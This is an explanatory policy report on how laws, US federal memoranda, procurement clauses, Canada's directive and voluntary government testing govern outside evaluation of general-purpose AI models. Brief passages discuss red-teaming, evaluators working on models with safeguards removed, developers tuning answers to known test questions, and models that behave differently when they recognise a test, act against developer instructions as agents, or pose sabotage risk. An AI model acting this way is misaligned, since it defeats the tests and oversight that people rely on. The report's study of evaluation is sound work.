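# Regulatory instruments for third-party evaluation of general-purpose AI models and access to them

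## Outside evaluation of AI models and the legal instruments that can require it

Outside evaluation of an AI model means that someone other than the company that trained it tests the model or examines how that company handles its risks. This section covers general-purpose models. A single one can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and many businesses build products on it. The definition behind *Recital 100* of the EU AI Act covers models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit into a variety of applications. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all qualify. The most capable are called frontier models, which US laws and bills on the subject define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

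Regulators have long required independent checks on cars, aircraft and food, but the developer of an AI model (the company that trains it) has usually decided who may evaluate it and for how long. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because academics test products already on the market and government bodies in the US and Britain test some models before release, though the government bodies also work by agreement with the developer. Legislators have several instruments for changing who decides.

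### Model, product and use

In June 2025, Maryland launched a bilingual chatbot to help families with SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for children. According to the Maryland Governor's Office, in *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, the chatbot used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and reduced calls to the state in a summer when more than 600,000 Marylanders received the benefit.

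The model here is Claude Sonnet, which Anthropic also offers to many other customers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). The product is the chatbot, which combines the model with an interface and any instructions, reference documents and filters its builders add. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction in recital 97, under which a model becomes an "AI system" only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this reasoning to AI agents, which usually have an interface and so usually count as systems. The use is a benefits office answering families' questions about a food programme with the chatbot's help.

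Maryland has since planned higher-stakes uses. Anthropic reports that caseworkers are to use Claude to check documents and validate people's eligibility, and that the state processes more than 150,000 such documents a month by hand. Other states are moving in the same direction, and a family can lose its benefits because of a mistake about eligibility. Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards.

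A test at one of these layers can miss a fault at another. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests general-purpose models on questions about SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, the best model answered 71.7% correctly in June 2026. (Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated, so the figure is no guide to the newest models.) That score doesn't show what happens in an office, where a caseworker might catch a wrong answer or might trust it and pass it on. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied this by measuring how a chatbot's suggestions changed the accuracy of caseworkers' own guidance. A test of that use, in turn, would hardly show whether the underlying model can help someone plan a cyberattack, because caseworkers don't ask a food-benefits chatbot for that kind of help.

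The distinction also affects who is held responsible for a fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the application rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. This remedy applied to the product, and the data may well have stayed in the model.

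Lawmakers have mostly focused on products and uses. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in the papers and official documents they reviewed, against 43 for "AI model". But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a practical reason to start with the model, because an improvement to a model reaches every product built on it, and an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. The paper adds that auditing models does not replace checks on particular uses. A benefits office whose chatbot runs on Claude Sonnet can test the chatbot on its own questions, but it cannot inspect the model's internals or investigate how Anthropic decided that the model was ready for release.

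### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Evaluators might give the model a hacking exercise, ask it about laboratory procedures relevant to biological weapons, or try to use prompts to get around its safeguards. This last kind of test is often called red-teaming. The result describes the model under the conditions of the test.

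An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also spend most of the time on documents and interviews.

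Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, points out that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that even one term can cover different jobs. Red-teaming to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad group of testers who are free to explore, whereas red-teaming to check a particular safeguard needs specialists who know what they are trying to elicit. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, distinguishes producing new facts from analysing existing evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, produces facts when it runs a dangerous-capability test, but it was judging someone else's evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck thinks the two tasks require such different skills that one organisation perhaps should not do both, and counts *Frontier AI Auditing* among the works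 that conflate them. Legislators therefore have to choose which task they want done, because a duty to hire "an auditor" may bring in a firm that is good at reviewing records but has never tested a model.

Audits also differ in the standard they apply. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce severe risks from their models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with one by May 2025. A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework contains. If a framework requires one biology test before each release, a compliance auditor would look for proof that the company ran the test and acted on the result as promised.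 An adequacy assessor would ask whether the test could have detected a dangerous model. A company with an undemanding framework can pass the compliance audit every year. The paper uses "review" for voluntary checks and "audit" for the usually more formal checks against legal obligations.

### What an outsider needs to see

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as any customer can. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its internal activity as it works on an answer, and can train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between.

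In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account of why the level of access matters. A black-box tester cannot try every possible input and has to guess which ones will expose a fault. The tester also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the flaw. An evaluator with white-box access can search for weaknesses automatically and can train the model a little further to check for hidden harmful abilities.

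In practice, outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, with limited information and days rather than weeks to work, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model in the same line as the one Maryland's chatbot uses.

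An auditor cannot tell from access to the model alone, however deep, whether the company keeps its promises. That requires evidence from the company's records and staff. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and staff interviews. They also want auditors to examine internal deployment, where a company uses a model within its own operations, perhaps long before release or with no plan to release it. A model used this way can still do harm, and the public cannot test it.

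### The case for outsiders, and the developers' worries

The first argument for outside checks is conflict of interest. A developer wants to release quickly but also has to decide whether its model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and identify groupthink as a separate problem that also affects honest companies. They also cite some direct evidence that outsiders find problems. Tests before release by the UK institute and by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, found safety problems that developers then fixed. These developers had agreed to the tests, so this evidence doesn't show how a reluctant company would respond to a bad result.

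Publication alone would not solve the problem, because much of the relevant evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason. A full description of how a safeguard against weapons questions works would help people get around it. An auditor can read such material in private and publish a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. The drawback, which the term conveys, is that readers must take the conclusion on trust.

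The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm a company's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. But it would give them only "the minimum information necessary", and it treats weights and training data as things to protect. The fear of leaks is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who studies a model with its refusals removed learns what an attacker would like to know, and that one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, though it gives no rate, and the third parties were not AI evaluators. Both groups of researchers think safeguards borrowed from other industries would keep the risk manageable.

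Cost is probably the weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that the lightest of their four levels of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding several million dollars a year. For a company that trains frontier models, staff time and delayed releases may well be a greater burden than the fee.

The objection that the tests are immature is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack a real network, and that a test on pathogens may measure knowledge of textbook microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. It adds that few organisations can do the work and that results are difficult to compare without technical standards. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy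 and Technology, a US civil-liberties group critical of the industry, likewise calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A developer's internal tests have the same weakness, so this is a stronger argument against giving a single test score legal force than against giving outsiders access. Not all developers oppose compulsory evaluation. OpenAI has endorsed a US measure that would require independent reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

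### The instruments

Eight instruments recur in laws and proposals. They differ in whom they bind, and a good deal turns on what each leaves open.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it compels | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The developer | Publishing or reporting documents, such as a safety framework or test results | Whether anyone outside checks them |
| Voluntary agreement | Only the parties that sign | The access and testing they have agreed on | Whether a developer signs at all, or stays |
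| Duty to admit evaluators | The developer | Letting outside evaluators test the model | Often, which evaluators and how deep they may look |
| Access right | The developer, once an authority invokes the power | Giving access to a model or records, with or without consent | Whether the authority has the staff and the will to use it |
| Mandatory audit | The developer | Engaging an independent auditor and opening its records | Whether the auditor judges compliance alone or adequacy as well |
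| Licensed verifier | The private assessor; the developer only if the law also makes verification compulsory | Meeting the state's conditions for approval as an assessor | What a developer gains or loses by verification |
| Developer licence | The developer | Obtaining official permission before training or releasing a model | What evidence earns the permission |
| Safe harbour | The developer and, if it is a rule of law, others who might sue | Refraining from lawsuits and account closures against good-faith testers | Access, which stays at whatever the tester already had |

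US bills call the licensed verifier an independent verification organization, or IVO. Unlike the other instruments, the safe harbour protects people who test models without a contract. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reported that experts at a workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers asked for such protection.

Legislators can combine these instruments, for instance by requiring an audit and licensing the firms that may carry it out. Compulsion by itself guarantees little. New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools under a law of 2021, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites research that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A voluntary agreement with generous access could teach an evaluator more about a model than a statutory audit confined to paperwork. To compare one scheme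 with another, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

- Who is covered? A threshold in computing operations is simple to apply, but it stands still while the industry grows, so more developers cross it over time. Brundage and colleagues prefer a moving line, which takes in models no more than a year behind the best.
- What access does the outsider get? This includes time, documents and staff as well as the model itself, and it matters who may refuse a request.
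- What does the outsider judge? It may be the model's abilities, the developer's compliance with its own framework, or the adequacy of its safeguards.
- What follows from a bad result? Homewood and colleagues consider three responses to a failed compliance review: carry on as planned, delay some activities until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all. A law can add publication, a fine or a ban on release, or it can leave the decision with the developer.

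## US rules on the government's own use of AI

The US executive branch's most detailed rules on AI apply to its own agencies. They are set out in three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, signed by its director, Russell Vought. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), governs how they buy it. Both were issued in April 2025. M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December 2025, adds terms for buying large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

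The two April memoranda replaced a pair from the Biden administration. The Federation of American Scientists says the new rules on use share elements with the old ones but are more flexible and more agency-driven. Both April memoranda were still on the White House list in July 2026. The main later change was a contract clause on AI, introduced in October 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies.

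None of these rules require an agency to find out whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

### What the memoranda exclude

M-25-21 covers AI that federal agencies, or others acting for them, develop, use or acquire. According to a footnote, it "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore have no duties under it, although they may take some on through contracts with agencies.

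The memo also excludes some activities from its scope, including making law or policy about AI outside government. It gives agencies no authority or instructions for requiring developers to submit their models for testing. A footnote recommends a November 2020 OMB memo, which covers AI applications outside government and ways to reduce barriers to their adoption.

The rules also exclude the development of test methods and standards for the public or the government as a whole. M-25-22 and M-26-04 repeat this exclusion and give methods for "evaluating or red-teaming AI capabilities" as an example. The exclusion probably has a sensible purpose, since a government laboratory that designs tests for everyone shouldn't have to follow rules written for offices that buy software. CAISI does this kind of work and tests some models by agreement with their developers. But as a result of the exclusion,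 a benefits office must test its own chatbot while the memoranda provide no common test of the model inside it.

The remaining large exclusion is for national security systems, which fall under other policies such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from M-25-21's risk practices for systems that are not national security systems, though the memo encourages them to follow the practices. President Trump gave the national security agencies separate instructions in June 2026. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that these instructions direct the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. The national security agencies presumably hold much of the government's expertise on cyberattacks and weapons, so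 the officials best placed to recognise a dangerous ability in a model mostly work outside the OMB rules.

### The duties for high-impact uses

Most safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing or government services. Human review of the output does not by itself take a use out of the category.

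The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, among them medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for benefits. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision, and the agency must then publish a summary of that explanation. The memo's reach depends heavily on how readily officials do this. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency might apply that advice to a tool that summarises applications, even if the recruiter reads little besides the summaries.

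Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses. They must safely stop any use that does not comply.

The first practice is testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use. Many agencies rent a model over the internet and have no access to its code, weights or training data. In that case, the memo requires the agency to use an alternative method, such as "querying the AI service and observing the outputs", which is black-box access, or giving its test data to the vendor and receiving the results. If the agency chooses the latter, the vendor tests its own product and can see the test questions.

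Black-box testing may well be enough for checking a chatbot's answers about food benefits, because the office knows the right answers and can compare them with the chatbot's. It works much less well for finding rare faults or abilities that do not normally show in the model's output, for the reasons Casper and colleagues gave. M-25-21 does not call for agencies to negotiate deeper access in such cases.

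The agency must then complete an impact assessment that records the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the model's suitability, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also set a schedule for reassessment. An independent reviewer then looks for gaps, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer works "within the agency" and must not have taken part in developing the AI. This gives the reviewer some independence from the project, but both still answer to the same agency head. No one outside the agency has to see the assessment before the AI goes into use. The agency's governance board must consult external experts only "as needed and appropriate".

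Once the AI is running, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes to the system or its circumstances. It must train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. These protections help someone whose application the system wrongly marks as incomplete, and a test of the underlying model could not replace them.

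Agencies can avoid some or all of the practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in or out where possible and apply the usual practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. Outside pilots, the Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it remains valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

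According to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies' Chief AI Officers are to promote adoption of lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI, while accountability follows existing government IT processes "instead of creating new layers of approvals". The officer who certifies pilots, grants waivers and sets up the process for independent review is therefore also responsible for getting AI adopted. An officer can do both jobs honestly, but the arrangement resembles the conflict of interest inside a developer's own safety team.

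### What vendors must provide

The purchasing rules give agencies somewhat more scope to evaluate AI products. Under M-25-22, an agency must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Its contract must let it evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed for an independent evaluation. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data in actual use and be inaccessible to the vendor.

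That last condition is in tension with M-25-21, which allows an agency to give its test data to the vendor. M-25-22 also permits vendor-run testing "when most appropriate", if the agency monitors it closely and, where practicable, receives enough detail to verify or reproduce the results. A careful office could keep one set of questions secret and give the vendor another. But the rules also allow an office to accept the vendor's results, and one with few technical staff will be tempted to do so.

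The contract must also describe the vendor's testing procedures, and it cannot prohibit the agency from sharing the procedures or their results internally. M-25-22 does not require the contract to let the agency publish them, so a hospital or bank using the same model may not learn of a fault that one office finds.

M-26-04 differs from the April memoranda because it applies to any large language model that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. It carries out a presidential order of July 2025 against what the order calls "woke AI". Models must be truthful when users seek facts, and must be ideologically neutral. To judge this, agencies must request four things from vendors:

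- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks, mitigations and test scores;
- guides or other resources that help people use the model properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, the model's standing instructions, content filters, bias test results and any changes made by a reseller. But the memo advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights".

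A model card may well report the developer's tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons or hacking, so an agency could learn something about severe risks from the developer's own account. M-26-04 does not require the developer to run such tests or the agency to check the results.

### A benefits chatbot under the rules

These memoranda do not cover the chatbot that Maryland built on Claude Sonnet, because OMB directs federal agencies, not states. Suppose instead that a federal benefits office buys a similar chatbot from a software company that rents the model from its developer.

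If the chatbot only explains how a programme works, the office might conclude that it is not high-impact. That conclusion is harder to defend if people need the chatbot to apply, because the ability to apply for critical benefits is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. If the office later uses the model to check documents and recommend who is eligible, as Maryland plans to do, it could hardly deny that the output is a principal basis for decisions. The office could begin with a short pilot in two regions and postpone most of the formal practices until the pilot ended.

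For the full launch, staff might write several hundred questions about income limits, deadlines and missing documents, ask the chatbot, and grade its answers. They might also test it in Spanish and check whether errors affect some applicants more than others. A colleague from another part of the agency would review the impact assessment. After launch, the office would sample conversations, repeat the tests every quarter and offer a human review to anyone wrongly refused. It would also have the developer's model card and use policy.

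These measures could reveal that a chatbot gives the wrong income limit. If the fault were serious and the office could not fix it, the office would have to stop using the chatbot, though the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

Several faults in the model could pass through every step without anyone looking for them. None of the three memoranda requires the office, the vendor or an outside evaluator to test:

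- whether the model can give substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- how easily a determined user can get round the safeguards against such help;
- whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or acts against its developer's instructions when it works as an agent;
- whether the developer protects the weights well enough to keep thieves from copying them;
- what the developer's staff do with the model, or with a more capable unreleased one, inside the company.

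M-25-21 gives agencies some basis for testing for deliberate misuse. Among the factors that can create risk, it lists outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions". It also mentions people who deliberately manipulate an AI system. A benefits office could reasonably test whether applicants can trick its chatbot into revealing another person's file. But the memo defines risk in terms of a decision or action that results from using the AI, and testing must reflect the expected use, so the office has little reason to spend its testing budget on whether the model can help with weapons or hacking.

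OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf AI collectively in their public 2025 inventories, on the grounds that reporting each one would be impracticable. Agencies still had to report high-impact uses individually. As a result, outsiders could not work out how many offices depended on the same model just by counting inventory entries.

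### Why the gap exists

OMB memorandum M-25-21 is based on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, under which OMB guides agencies on their own use of AI. OMB can therefore order a benefits office to test a chatbot, but it would need new authority from Congress to order a developer to give inspectors access to a model.

The rules also apply to individual uses of AI rather than to models. This suits their purpose, since the same model can be harmless when it drafts a press release and harmful when it recommends cutting off someone's benefits. But a model used by 50 offices may be assessed for 50 different tasks without anyone examining the model itself. M-25-21 directs agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance where they can, which saves work but doesn't broaden what the assessments cover.

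These rules also address different harms. They mainly protect people about whom the government makes a decision, such as applicants, patients, suspects and employees, who can receive an explanation or appeal. Someone whose hospital closes because a criminal used a model to attack its computers has no relationship with the agency that uses the same model, so a right to appeal a benefits decision would not help them.

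The statutes explain why OMB did not fill the gap, and the administration's policy largely explains why nobody else in the executive branch has. The Biden administration's rules on agency use had much the same limits, but a separate executive order of 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025, on the day OMB issued M-26-04, he signed an order against state AI laws which declared that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research, *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*). In September 2026, at the launch of an executive order and an industry accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White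 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Defenders of the memoranda can reply that the exclusions are a sensible division of labour, keeping rules for users of AI apart from rules for developers. A benefits office knows its applicants and its rules, but it has no biologists or expert hackers. On this view, it would waste money repeating a dangerous-capability test that specialists could run once for the whole country. If every agency had to examine every model in depth, small offices might give up useful tools or copy each other's paperwork instead of doing their own evaluations.

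This seems right about the benefits office, since requiring it to test for biological weapons would be a poor way to protect anyone. But someone else then has to do that testing. At the federal level, that work depends mainly on voluntary agreements with developers, and only a few states have laws that bind developers directly. The reply is a good reason to keep such tests out of M-25-21, but it doesn't establish who should be required to run them.

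### Purchasing power as a substitute

The government might use contracts to get what it has not required by law, because it is a large customer and developers want its business. After the president's order on ideological bias, OMB took less than five months to issue M-26-04, which attached conditions to every new purchase of a language model and gave agencies three more months to update their procedures. Under the memo, agencies should make the important conditions "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In principle, OMB could use the same method to require a recent outside evaluation for dangerous capabilities before any federal sale.

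The GSA clause goes further than the memoranda. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model processes government data. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting terms of service. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government reserves the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its answers worse.

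The wording on assessments is broad enough to include a hacking test. The earlier June 2026 draft was more explicit that the government could run unannounced tests, using benchmarks it had not disclosed in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. That draft also required reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. An evaluator could do a fair amount in 30 days, which is longer than the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

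The clause comes closer to an access right than anything in the OMB memoranda, but it only allows the government to test and does not require it to. An automated assessment presumably gives the government only black-box access. If the result is bad, the government can stop using the product but cannot prevent the developer from offering the model to other customers. The clause is also a policy that GSA can rescind.

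Resellers are another difficulty. According to M-26-04, when an agency buys through an intermediary, the information it gets depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". The final GSA clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach in a comment that Will quotes: "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle is reasonable for protecting data but nearly the opposite of what model evaluation needs, because a developer that supplies a model to a cloud company without handling government data may have no obligations under the clause.

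Congress has also used the government's position as a buyer. The defence authorization act for 2026 requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate their AI models for safety, efficacy and fairness. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it requires similar testing standards for publicly available models such as ChatGPT when these agencies use them. The act also prohibits compelling vendors to alter models to favour particular viewpoints. Lau and colleagues call its guardrails "very limited". However, they apply to agencies that M-25-21 exempts, and a safety test of a public model could produce findings of wider interest. But the duty again falls on the agency that uses the model, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to publish test results.

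The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises doubt about whether the government wants to use its purchasing power to secure safeguards at all. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

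A federal appeals court voted two to one in September 2026 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

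The two sides disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model, not about whether outsiders may test it. Even if the Pentagon was right that elected governments, rather than companies, should make such decisions, the dispute shows a problem for evaluation. The government used its full purchasing power to press a developer to remove its restrictions. Another administration might use that power to demand stricter testing, but nothing in the instrument favours that outcome. Expelling a developer from federal contracts is also a blunt sanction, because the government loses the right to test the developer's models under those contracts while the company's other customers keep using them.

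### Canada's outside reviewers

Canada has changed one feature of this arrangement, the reviewer inside the agency. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. A department first completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system on one of four levels, based on its likely effects on matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests.

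Systems on the lowest level need no peer review. On the two middle levels the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and on the highest level at least two. The experts can come from a government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist firm. Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal can also meet the requirement. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into operation.

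This improves on the American rule because a professor who finds a flaw in a benefits system does not depend on the benefits agency for promotion, and publication makes the finding harder for the agency to ignore. The reviewer is still not fully independent, because the department chooses the reviewer, who may work elsewhere in the federal government. A published summary may also omit what the reviewer found most troubling.

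But the Canadian directive shares the larger limits of the OMB memoranda. It binds departments and concerns decisions about people. A chatbot that only answers general questions would probably not need a review. If the chatbot helped decide eligibility, the reviewer would examine that task and have no particular reason to check whether the underlying model could assist a cyberattack.

Unlike M-25-21, the directive requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test the components for purposes such as an audit or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to examine them. This works best for software that a supplier delivers to the department. A department that rents a general-purpose model over the internet has no copy to give a reviewer, and its contract may be with a reseller that has no copy either.

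## Voluntary testing by the US and British governments

Government specialists at CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain already run the tests for dangerous abilities that the rules for agencies leave out. Both bodies examine frontier models before release, often with the safeguards switched off, but neither can require a developer to take part.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

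CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Each company would give the government access to its major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

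On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. A model is covered only if its developer has signed an agreement, whatever the model's size.

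NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see abilities that refusals would hide. Evaluators from across government can join in through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons expert with a security clearance can presumably judge a model's answers against knowledge that no private evaluator has. NIST describes this work as evaluation rather than an audit. Its announcement does not mention model weights, company records or interviews with staff, though CAISI may get some of these.

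CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that remained unreleased. A few results are public, including those from joint tests with AISI of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. NIST gave only the total for the full set, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations found a serious problem or what the developers did next. The only remedy the agreements offer is voluntary action by the developer, and NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among their purposes.

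### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company says has found thousands of software vulnerabilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates a second voluntary way for the government to access developers' models, mainly through the security agencies.

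The order directs officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the scheme, although a month earlier NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary government contact for testing.

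A developer can ask the government whether a promising new model qualifies, but neither this nor any later step is required. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that the partners can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

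An earlier draft called for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow down products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The cut to 30 days is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the framework.

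The order has two other gaps. Designation depends on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The access period is counted back from a release, so it never begins if a company keeps a model for its own staff, although the company can consult the government while the model is under development.

Section 3(c) bars the agencies that carry out the order from reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a law requiring a licence.

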